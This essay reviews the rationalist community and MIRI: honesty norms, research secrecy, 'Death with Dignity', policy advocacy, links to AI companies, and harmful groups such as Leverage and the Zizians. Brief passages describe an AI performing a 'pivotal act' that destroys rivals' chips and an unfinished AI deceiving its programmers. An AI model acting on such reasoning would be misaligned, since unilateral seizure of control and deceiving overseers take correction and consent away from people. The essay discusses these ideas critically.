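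The best evidence that overconfidence is useful comes from its effect on other people. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that people who overrated their ability gained higher status in groups, because others took them to be competent. That can help the overconfident person, but the group may end up following the wrong leader.

### When would an honest person lie?

A cause might also gain by misleading people on purpose. Many rationalists object to any persuasion that would stop working if the listener understood it, and Salamon promised in 2016 that CFAR would avoid it. *Deep Honesty*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives a practical reason to avoid it. Capable people are especially likely to notice a disingenuous sales pitch, and they have no reason to tell the speaker, so a campaign can lose the people it most wants without finding out.

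For a long time Yudkowsky would keep silent but wouldn't say anything literally false, a rule he took from the wizards in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he explained why he had never recommended this rule to others. It requires quick wits, because a person who feels terrible has to find a true answer to "How are you?" that doesn't start an awkward conversation. He also couldn't promise to follow it absolutely, because he would lie to Nazis about Jews hidden in his attic. Refusing to answer wouldn't protect them unless he also refused on days when he had nothing to hide, and then he could hardly answer any question about his life.

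Yudkowsky proposed that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest about when they would lie. Suppose a friend thinks there is a 90% chance that he spent last night at home, a 9% chance that he was on a secret date and a 1% chance that he was hiding a fugitive. Yudkowsky has said that he would decline to discuss a date but would lie about a fugitive. If he says he was at home, he could be lying, but the friend can still rule out the date. The chance that he was at home rises to 0.90 ÷ 0.91, or about 98.9%, and the chance that he was hiding a fugitive rises to about 1.1%.

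In one of his examples, honesty conflicts with a cause. He imagines that he robbed a bank during a temporary schizophrenic breakdown, that the public doesn't know, and that admitting it might ruin his work. He wrote that he would first try to avoid the question or say something technically true, but might eventually conceal the robbery. He would still tell people who needed to know whether he could break down again, and he would give up some positions of trust. This answer is candid, but it depends on his own opinion of how much the world needs his work. Someone who thinks he is helping to prevent human extinction will easily conclude that his work is worth protecting. MIRI's donors might also reasonably want to be told.

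Yudkowsky worried that the idea was too subtle, and that people would hear it as permission to lie as long as they admitted it when asked. He insisted that they make only exceptions they would defend in public. In a review for LessWrong, Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty* accepted that he couldn't demand more honesty from others than he could manage himself, and wanted people to discuss where they draw the line. Pace would lie, for example, to free a friend imprisoned by a corrupt government.

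*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply from the same year, points out that words are ambiguous, so it is often unclear what counts as literally false. A speaker can also mislead people with clearly true sentences. For example, a fundraiser might say that donations doubled last year without mentioning that the increase came from one man who has since stopped giving. Listeners may mind such omissions more than speakers expect. Yudkowsky cited seven experiments (3,883 participants in total) in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, while their listeners often thought the opposite.

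### MIRI keeps its research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It was looking for new foundations for AI systems that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to ordinary machine learning. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a student today can learn to think clearly about how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700.

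MIRI was afraid that a clearer understanding of intelligence would also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries, such as interval arithmetic, carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic stores an upper and a lower limit for each number, which shows how large a computer's rounding errors could be but doesn't make the computer faster. But probability theory turned out to be central to the development of machine learning. MIRI thought it couldn't predict which of the two its own results would resemble, and that it might take years to find out.

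MIRI also argued that privacy would help its researchers think. Several had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. It added that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. It compared its work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations.

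MIRI expected that it would be harder to hire people, raise money and get useful criticism. To illustrate the effect of losing criticism, suppose each of ten colleagues has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If another 90 people read the work and each has only a 0.5% chance, because they understand it less well, the total rises to about 62%. Outsiders can therefore be valuable reviewers even if MIRI was right that most of them misunderstood its papers.

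The policy also left MIRI with less to show the wider field. MIRI agreed that outreach could be very valuable, but thought plenty of others were already doing it. A few months later, machine learning researchers criticised OpenAI for withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because nobody else could check its claims about the model's dangers. OpenAI released the full model that November. MIRI had described its work in much vaguer terms, so outsiders could check even less of it.

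MIRI had less trouble hiring and raising money than it had feared, at least at first. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff and said it expected more, and in 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone. But according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong.

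Other people can't answer that question for him, because they haven't seen the work. Some of what MIRI did publish that year has lasted longer: researchers were still building on Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian theory in 2026. This is weak evidence for openness, since MIRI described its public work as unrepresentative, but it does show that outsiders can develop an unfinished idea when they have access to it. Secrecy also makes a failure less useful, because another group could spend three years on the same approach without knowing that MIRI had tried it.

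### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously would not solve the alignment problem, and that people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The date and title made many readers wonder whether he was serious, but a colleague at MIRI explained, with his approval, that only the title and the last answer in the post were jokes.

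Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working without having to believe that they would probably succeed. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working will often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that the odds are better than they are. Yudkowsky proposed that they instead change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival.

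He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and a project that doubles them adds one bit of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | After one bit of dignity | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

On this scale, a researcher who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see that one plan is twice as good as another. But one bit is worth far more lives when the chances of survival are close to even than when they are near zero. A reader pointed out that expected value therefore favours plans that would work if the pessimists were wrong and the chances were close to even, whereas the logarithmic scale does not. Yudkowsky recognised this difference in his own life, and wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned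 himself out, when survival had seemed about 50% likely.

In much of the post, Yudkowsky warns against basing plans on comfortable assumptions. A person might reason that her plan can work only if AI companies cooperate, and that everyone will die anyway if they don't, so she may as well assume they will cooperate. Yudkowsky answered that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about one in 3,000. He thought any real hope would come as a surprise, and that only people who had kept an accurate view of their situation would be able to use it. His warning still allows a researcher to work on one part of a plan whose other parts are uncertain, provided she remembers how uncertain those parts are.

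He also rejected exaggerating how much hope there was in order to keep people calm or raise money. He argued that if good people lied, their words would carry no information and they would lose the ability to coordinate. He expected some readers to react badly to his pessimism, but by then he thought avoiding panic hadn't achieved much.

A popular reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the slogan depressing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player works out which cards, or "outs", could still save her and plays as though she will draw one. The reply's author had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. Critics answered that, unlike a card player who knows what is in her deck, nobody knows every way humanity might survive. Someone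 may therefore pursue a dangerous plan because she thinks it is the only one left, and ruin better plans she hadn't noticed. Nobody seems to have tested which slogan makes people work better, and it probably varies from person to person.

Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about the facts. In *Success without dignity* he said that he hadn't heard a knockdown argument for doom, and he sketched how people might survive the first dangerous period with fairly ordinary safety measures and some luck. He granted that many people would find this picture vague and wishful. Outside the community, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly thought the danger was far smaller still, so they didn't need a way to cope with near-certain death.

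Yudkowsky set out his technical reasons in *AGI Ruin*, two months after the April post. He thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he feared they wouldn't find the simple methods that work until it was too late. For decades, for example, most neural networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to pass signals between their layers. Researchers eventually found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. They could take decades to find it because a bad network did no great harm. Whether they can work on alignment in the same way depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems before a mistake becomes fatal. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also differed mainly on this point.

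### MIRI turns to the public

In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the development of advanced AI in a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the halt. EA Forum readers argued over what he had proposed. One explained that he wanted governments to adopt a policy that could lead to strikes, and wasn't asking for any particular strike now. Another thought this went well beyond an ordinary treaty with penalties.

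The proposal would probably have sounded more moderate without the air strikes. But a ban that covers countries unwilling to sign it may require force, and people who learned this later could fairly have accused him of misleading them. Mentioning air strikes made it easy for critics to dismiss him, but gave other readers a more accurate idea of what he was asking for.

In January 2024, MIRI explained its own turn to policy and public argument in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, so they thought governments would have to stop the most dangerous AI projects. They also thought candid statements could make such a halt easier to discuss. A reader admired the humility it took for one of the original alignment organisations to change course, but wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge would have the skills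 for politics.

Soares later argued that candour was also more persuasive. In June 2025 he wrote that, in his experience, officials took the danger more seriously when people stated it plainly than when they presented it apologetically. If he is right, honesty and effectiveness don't conflict here. But his evidence has the gap that *Deep Honesty* describes, because an official put off by his bluntness would have little reason to tell him.

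That September he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training without understanding what results, so a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone pursuing them. They want an international ban on building one, strict enough that nobody could own more than about eight of the most powerful 2024 chips without supervision.

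Some of the strongest criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who also worry about AI. William MacAskill thought the book moved too quickly from the claim that alignment will be imperfect to the claim that it will fail catastrophically, and that it neglected what people could learn from less capable systems. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that the book's case depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities that it barely defended. From outside that group, the science writer Adam Becker argued in *The Atlantic* that such warnings help AI companies by making their technology sound more powerful than it is.

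Some people suspected that the confidence of the title was exaggerated for effect. Yudkowsky apparently believes it, since his own estimate has been close to 100% for years. But not all his colleagues were so sure. In an internal survey in about 2021, five MIRI researchers gave probabilities of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% that AI would turn out very badly. The survey asked a somewhat different question, and people may have changed their minds by 2025. Still, when an organisation promotes its leaders' book, readers may assume that its staff agree more than they do.

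MIRI published a draft of an international agreement in November 2025. By October 2026 no country had adopted the ban that the book proposes.

### Conflict or disagreement?

Epistemic rationality, as Yudkowsky defined it, concerns the accuracy of a person's beliefs. Someone who keeps a true discovery to herself can therefore be rational in both the epistemic and the instrumental sense. If she should have shared it, that is because she values honesty or because others could have helped her. MIRI hoped that its privacy policy would help its researchers think better and avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI, but the policy also meant that outsiders could learn less from MIRI and teach it less. Someone who shared MIRI's aims could still oppose the policy if she expected it to slow the research down.

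The disputes over "Death With Dignity" and the book were largely about facts. Yudkowsky would have much less reason to demand an immediate ban if he came to believe that people could safely learn from weaker systems, and MacAskill would have more reason to demand one if he came to believe that they couldn't. Neither recommended a false belief or asked the other to hide what he thought.

The alignment researcher who lost motivation is a better example of a real conflict. Suppose her project has a 2% chance of success if she works on it full-time, but knowing this discourages her so much that she does half the work and the chance falls to 1%. If she wrongly believed the chance was 20%, she would work full-time and double her real chance of success. But if a colleague then offered her a place on another project with a 5% chance, she would turn it down because she believed her own had a 20% chance.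 The false belief helps her only while she has no better option, and she would need an accurate belief to recognize one.

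## Does the aim of winning encourage people to take control into their own hands?

Critics of LessWrong say that the ideal of winning pushes people to ignore anyone who stands in the way of their plans. A researcher who believes that humanity will die unless her plan works has a strong reason to do this. The criticism depends on people holding three beliefs: that nothing matters as much as how AI turns out, that rules deserve respect only while following them gets better results, and that they and their friends can tell when breaking the rules would work better. Someone who holds all three might gather as much power as she can, or decide that she is entitled to lie, steal or kill.

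The definition of winning includes none of these beliefs, because a person can value obeying the law or keeping her word for its own sake. But the expected-value argument may persuade her that AI matters more than anything else, and if she accepts heroic responsibility, she won't leave the problem to whoever is in charge.

### A small team with a superintelligence

MIRI originally planned to build a superintelligence itself. Wei Dai has recalled that as late as about 2013 it meant to do so with a small team, which might have included only one philosopher. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) says that, as he understands it, MIRI chose this plan because its researchers doubted that anyone could align an AI built by ordinary methods. Their AI was supposed to act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, so its makers weren't planning to rule for their own benefit.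 But they would still have decided, without asking anyone, how to work out what humanity would want and when to switch the AI on.

By about 2016 MIRI was moving towards a narrower aim, which was for whoever built the first powerful AI to use it for a "pivotal act", a single step that prevented everyone else from building a dangerous one and gave people time to work out the rest. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys the world's specialised chips for training AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

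LessWrong's readers still argue over whether this was a plan to take over the world. Defenders say that blocking one technology is very different from replacing governments, and that MIRI was mostly describing what somebody with a powerful AI should do, not what MIRI would do. Critics answer that a private group that destroyed other people's computers would be committing an enormous crime and would then have to hold off any government that tried to stop it. A group able to do that could also do much more, and the rest of the world would have only the group's word that it would stop there.

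Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even intending a pivotal act does harm. Governments and rival companies have good reason to fear a team that plans to disable their equipment, so they may race against it or try to shut it down. He preferred to help many institutions regulate AI by legitimate means.

Acting alone is also risky when several groups can do it. Suppose ten teams could each perform a pivotal act that would be disastrous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently and any of them may go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. But the same requirement could block a team that was right when most of the others were wrong, which is what people who favour acting alone fear. MIRI now asks governments to halt the most dangerous projects, which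 would leave that power with states.

### Links to the AI companies

People from the community helped start or fund all three companies that Ngo considers the leaders in AI. Shane Legg discussed AI with Yudkowsky online before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at an event Thiel co-hosted with MIRI, and Thiel's fund became an early investor. Thiel told Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of DeepMind, that Yudkowsky's endorsement had meant a lot. Mallaby adds that one of Thiel's partners was the driving force behind the investment.

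Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly in response to warnings about advanced AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, but TechCrunch has reported that only about $133 million in donations arrived. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the money. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round that year.

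These links show who met, advised and paid whom, but not that the companies would never have existed without them. Some people have since claimed more, including Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but Yudkowsky wanted the company stopped, and Altman may have enjoyed saying this about him.

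Cade Metz, a technology reporter for *The New York Times*, has been writing a book. According to a 2025 letter to him from Zack Davis, a longtime LessWrong writer, its thesis is that a little-known internet ideology drove the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis objected to Metz's comparison of this ideology to a religion. He wrote that people had read the arguments about AI and found them convincing as a literal description of the world, much as they might be convinced that an asteroid was coming. If he is right, they were moved mainly by a belief about AI, and someone with no interest in the ideal of winning could have reacted the same way.

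Ngo makes the most detailed accusation, arguing that researchers who joined OpenAI to work on alignment did much of the work that led to ChatGPT. They developed a way of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. By his reading of OpenAI's results, people preferred a model trained this way to one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Christiano defends the research by saying that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead. OpenAI's comparison supports Ngo on how much the ratings helped, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to try the same thing.

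Some people justified working on more capable systems by arguing that holding back would create an "overhang". If researchers developed AI slowly while computers kept getting cheaper, someone could later combine the neglected ideas with much more computing power, and AI would improve in a dangerous jump. They concluded that it was safer to make the progress now. The argument could hold for one bottleneck while others remain. But Ngo complains that people used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow.

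Ngo thinks people wanted to do something that felt important, and that they could nearly always find a scenario in which it would help. He also blames them for being too afraid of powerful colleagues to object. But he associates this way of choosing research with effective altruism more than with MIRI, whose researchers mostly tried to understand intelligence without calculating the effect of each project. Ngo used to work at OpenAI and now does the kind of theoretical research that MIRI favoured, so he isn't a neutral judge between the two. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His history also can't show how much the researchers' arguments contributed to the speedup, since money and ambition led plenty of people who had never heard of those arguments to do similar work.

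### Does AI safety seek power?

Two years earlier, while still at OpenAI, Ngo had called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He meant that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who share their concerns when awarding jobs and grants. Some also try to keep research or AI models from being released.

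Every group that wants to get something done has to seek some power. Ngo thought the AI safety community sought it more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members care unusually strongly about results, and power is useful for achieving almost any result. They feel they have little time and that nobody else will act. They have also concentrated on persuading a small elite.

Ngo expected other people to resist. They can't check anyone's motives, and selfish people also claim to need power for the common good, so they sensibly ask who would gain from a policy as well as whether the argument for it is sound. He cited criticism of companies that withheld their models, suspicion of billionaires' charities, and the growth of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He also predicted that the struggle would get harder as AI became more important and attracted people who are extremely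 good at winning power.

Ngo proposed that people in AI safety work on informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much control. He also wanted them to care less about whether officials were already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, since competent officials would become worried as the evidence grew. But he thought the most important change was to stop believing it was their job to ensure that things go well. Someone with a plan sufficient for success has to worry that other people will spoil it, so she tries to control them. When they resist, she worries more and tries harder. Ngo suggested instead making contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated.

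This criticism applies to planning backwards as well as to lobbying. A researcher who lists everything that must happen for AI to be safe will find that much of the list is other people's decisions. She can still use the list to choose her own work, as long as she doesn't conclude that she has to control everything on it.

Several readers pointed out that OpenAI, Ngo's employer, was seeking far more power than the people he was criticising, and that some of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like OpenAI. He had left companies out because everyone already expected them to seek power, and he added a note about his employer. His job is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

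Another reader asked how Ngo knew that AI safety sought more power than the Fabian Society or the Sierra Club. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups and had given reasons, but neither had measurements. Somebody could compare how much of their budgets such groups spend on lobbying and recruitment, although a small group with influential contacts might gain more power than a larger, better-funded one.

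There was also disagreement about what counts as taking control. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that asking the US government to stop dangerous AI projects gives hardly any power to the person asking. This is a good defence of someone who only makes the request, but it works less well if she hopes that she or her friends will then decide which AI models are safe enough to release. Habryka also denied that there was a single community, since some of the organisations involved were in open conflict with others. Ngo answered that outsiders see much less difference between them, just as an atheist might see little difference between two Protestant churches.

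### Rules against one's own cleverness

Yudkowsky warned his readers about seizing power in October 2008, a few months before LessWrong opened. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* he suggested that people evolved to believe they would use power better than the current rulers, and then to use it for themselves once they had it, because ancestors who did this left more descendants. Their belief could be sincere, since a rebel who honestly believes in his own goodness is more convincing. If this is right, a person's sincere belief that she would rule well is weak evidence that she would.

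Six days later, Yudkowsky drew a practical conclusion in *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems right. The community's wiki entry, *Ethical injunction*, gives the example of robbing a bank to pay for a good cause. Yudkowsky said that someone who concludes that robbing the bank is right is more likely to be mistaken than correct, though he didn't say that it could never be right.

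Suppose robbery for a good cause is right in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a woman recognises all such cases but also wrongly approves of robbery in 5% of the others. She will approve of about 51 robberies in every 1,000 cases, and only one of them will be right. She makes few mistakes overall, but when she decides that a robbery is right, she is almost certainly wrong.

Yudkowsky gave two main reasons to expect such mistakes. People's judgement is biased in their own favour, and some kinds of action occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons that nobody had considered. A liar, for example, may have to tell more lies to protect the first, and can't know in advance which facts could expose it.

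Yudkowsky argued that a clever reader who tries to allow for these problems and redo the calculation would be doing so with the same biased mind. He compared her to an unfinished AI that decides to deceive its programmers. Such an AI's goals have probably gone wrong, so he would want it to shut down automatically instead of checking whether the deception was justified. A faulty AI would probably decide that it was. He also noticed that people who thought they had outgrown their ethics always wanted looser rules. If they had been correcting mistakes, some of them should have wanted stricter ones.

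Yudkowsky found at least one case hard to judge. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs put a bomb on a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them on board and let them go because they told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. The saboteurs considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky wrote that Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but that he couldn't say a word against what the saboteurs had done. He wasn't sure that any injunction should hold in every possible situation.

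Injunctions are compatible with the ideal of winning, because someone who always keeps them may do better over her lifetime than someone who decides each case separately. Yudkowsky took one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason: he preferred to judge methods rather than individual acts. But if an injunction is justified by its results, a person can persuade herself that her situation is an exception. LessWrong encouraged its readers to reconsider almost every question, although an injunction works best if they never reconsider it.

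Yudkowsky's examples are also mostly things that everyone already considers wrong, such as murder, robbery and lying. Founding an AI company is legal and respectable, and nobody feels the horror that might make them stop. But his account of how power corrupts would apply equally to the founder.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study psychology and improve the world on a very large scale. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in 2021 that the plan relied on members of a small team making themselves as effective as Elon Musk. She also described the severe psychological harm she had suffered there.

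Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025) is the fullest comparison of such groups. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups in or near the rationalist community. Members of Leverage charted how a person's beliefs and goals fitted together, and tried to state what they "really" believed. Someone who reported in this way that she didn't love her partner might leave him, even though she was only annoyed that day. Members later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny changes of expression. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Eventually the organisation split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

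Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame. A trainer might spend six hours breaking someone down and then lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions. The members lived together, and Leverage provided meals, transport and something like therapy, so leaving meant losing nearly everything at once. Leverage's research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups didn't notice what was happening in the rest.

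### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

A few days after Curzi's account appeared, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published a post comparing it with her own experience there and around CFAR. During a psychotic episode in 2017, she had believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She connected the episode with an environment where people thought that a few researchers might decide humanity's future and that a dangerous idea could help end it. Colleagues were told not to ask what others were working on, and she wrote that someone had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, in case the discussion made it arrive sooner.

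Other people disputed how much blame MIRI and CFAR deserved. Some who had worked there didn't recognise the atmosphere Taylor described, and many readers thought the comparison with Leverage was unfair. Scott Alexander argued that she had left out the influence of a small circle of friends outside both organisations, though he later noted that the circle's central figure disagreed with him. Her account is good evidence of how the work felt to her, and parts of it fit what MIRI has said about its own secrecy, but it can't show what caused her illness.

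Taylor also mentioned other people in the community who had become seriously ill. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues found that about 27 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. If the community had 3,000 members, we should expect about eight new cases in ten years, and probably more because many members were young adults. Several cases could therefore have occurred whether or not the community made anyone ill.

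### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around Jack LaSota, who blogged under the name Ziz. Brennan writes that people have linked the group to six violent deaths. The Zizians had fallen out with the rest of the community well before the violence, and in 2019 police arrested four people at their protest against MIRI and CFAR.

In November 2022, tenants in Vallejo, California, allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword, and he shot one of them dead. Weeks later, somebody shot the parents of another associate of the group in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025, someone killed Lind, who was due to testify about the 2022 attack, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with his murder. Three days later, a US Border Patrol agent and an associate of the group died in a gunfight in Vermont. Prosecutors charged the associate's companion with the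 agent's murder. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota that February on trespassing and weapons charges, not for any of the killings.

When Brennan's essay appeared in August 2025, no one had been convicted over the deaths, and no one had been charged with the Pennsylvania killings. Claims about who was responsible, or why, are therefore allegations. Brennan admits that any account of what went on inside the group is speculative, because it has no former members to interview.

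Brennan nevertheless blames an obscure version of decision theory that Zizians had defended for years, in which people should always escalate when someone threatens them. This rule resembles the claim in functional decision theory that an agent should refuse blackmail if its refusal would have deterred the blackmailer. But deterrence has to work extremely well to justify fighting. Suppose a woman loses 1 unit whenever she gives way to a threat and 100 whenever she fights. A reputation for fighting benefits her only if it prevents more than 99% of the threats she would otherwise face. A police officer who stops her car knows nothing about her decision theory, so it can't deter him.

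### What explains these groups?

Most of Brennan's interviewees thought beliefs were the main cause. Snyder's case may support them, since he reportedly had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog. The journalist Ian Leslie writes that the two never met. If so, nobody had the chance to isolate Snyder or deprive him of sleep. But this is only one case, and many other people read the blog without hurting anyone.

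The beliefs Brennan considers dangerous are close to the ideal of winning. Rationalists admire "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even if this requires unusual actions or breaking rules, and "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies. Brennan thinks these helped rationalists respond well to the coronavirus and to AI. But a person who acts on an eccentric theory will suffer much more from its mistakes than one who only talks about it, and can't learn from the experience of all the people who did the normal thing.

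People could also exploit others' concern for the greater good. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, they should spend almost any amount of time and money on helping him recover. This argument has the same form as the argument for preventing extinction, and its conclusion depends just as heavily on an estimate that nobody had checked.

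Isolation made such claims harder to check. When a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, he asked several others for their opinion and sent only one who agreed with him to talk to her. If each of four people has a 30% chance of taking his side, the chance that at least one will is 76%. The follower would hear from a friend who thought he was right, and never learn how many of the others disagreed.

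Many members were also struggling before they joined. Some were mentally ill or had nowhere else to live, and Brennan thinks the Sequences attract such people by seeming to promise that better thinking will solve all their problems. People with few alternatives are easier to mistreat and find it harder to leave. But Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he believed that the future depended on him getting out of bed. He learned to program, recovered, and now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

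Blume's case suggests that neither hardship nor the community's beliefs are enough to produce a harmful group. How people spent their days seems to have mattered more. People at Benton House learned to drive and looked for jobs, while members of the worst groups spent up to ten hours at a time discussing one another's motives. The same difference appeared inside Leverage, where the people launching a cryptocurrency did better than those analysing one another. This is the most informative comparison in the essay because both sets of people had the same leader and shared many ideas. However, the more stable members may have chosen the more practical work.

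### Who should we compare them with?

Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. One interviewee suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that people just notice murders more when an unusual philosophy is involved.

Suppose 10,000 people belonged to the community for fifteen years. At the average American rate of about 6 killings per 100,000 people a year, we would expect them to have killed nine people. Six people died in the cases linked to the Zizians, and four of them were outside the group, so even if every allegation is true, the total is four, which is below average. But rationalists are mostly well-educated professionals. If people like them kill at a tenth of the average rate, we would expect about one killing, and four looks high. The four deaths also involve one small circle, so they are closer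 to a single event than to four independent ones, and we can't learn much about a rate from a single event.

To blame the ideal of winning, we would need to compare people who adopted it with people of similar age, education, health and housing who didn't. Effective altruists would be a useful comparison, because many of them also care about results and fear AI, but fewer learned their ideas from the Sequences. Members of meditation groups and start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area would also be useful, because they often live and work together without believing that the world is about to end. If harmful groups were just as common among these people, living arrangements would be a better explanation than the ideal. If harmful groups were common only among people who expected AI to kill everyone, that fear would be more to blame.

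Researchers would also have to choose the groups before knowing how they turned out. Brennan started mainly with groups that were already notorious, so the inquiry doesn't show how many others had the same beliefs and came to no harm. Nobody seems to have done such a study. Brennan advises people to keep friends outside the community and to separate their work from their housing and therapy. Brennan suggests that rationalists return to discussing ethical injunctions, which Yudkowsky had proposed seventeen years earlier.
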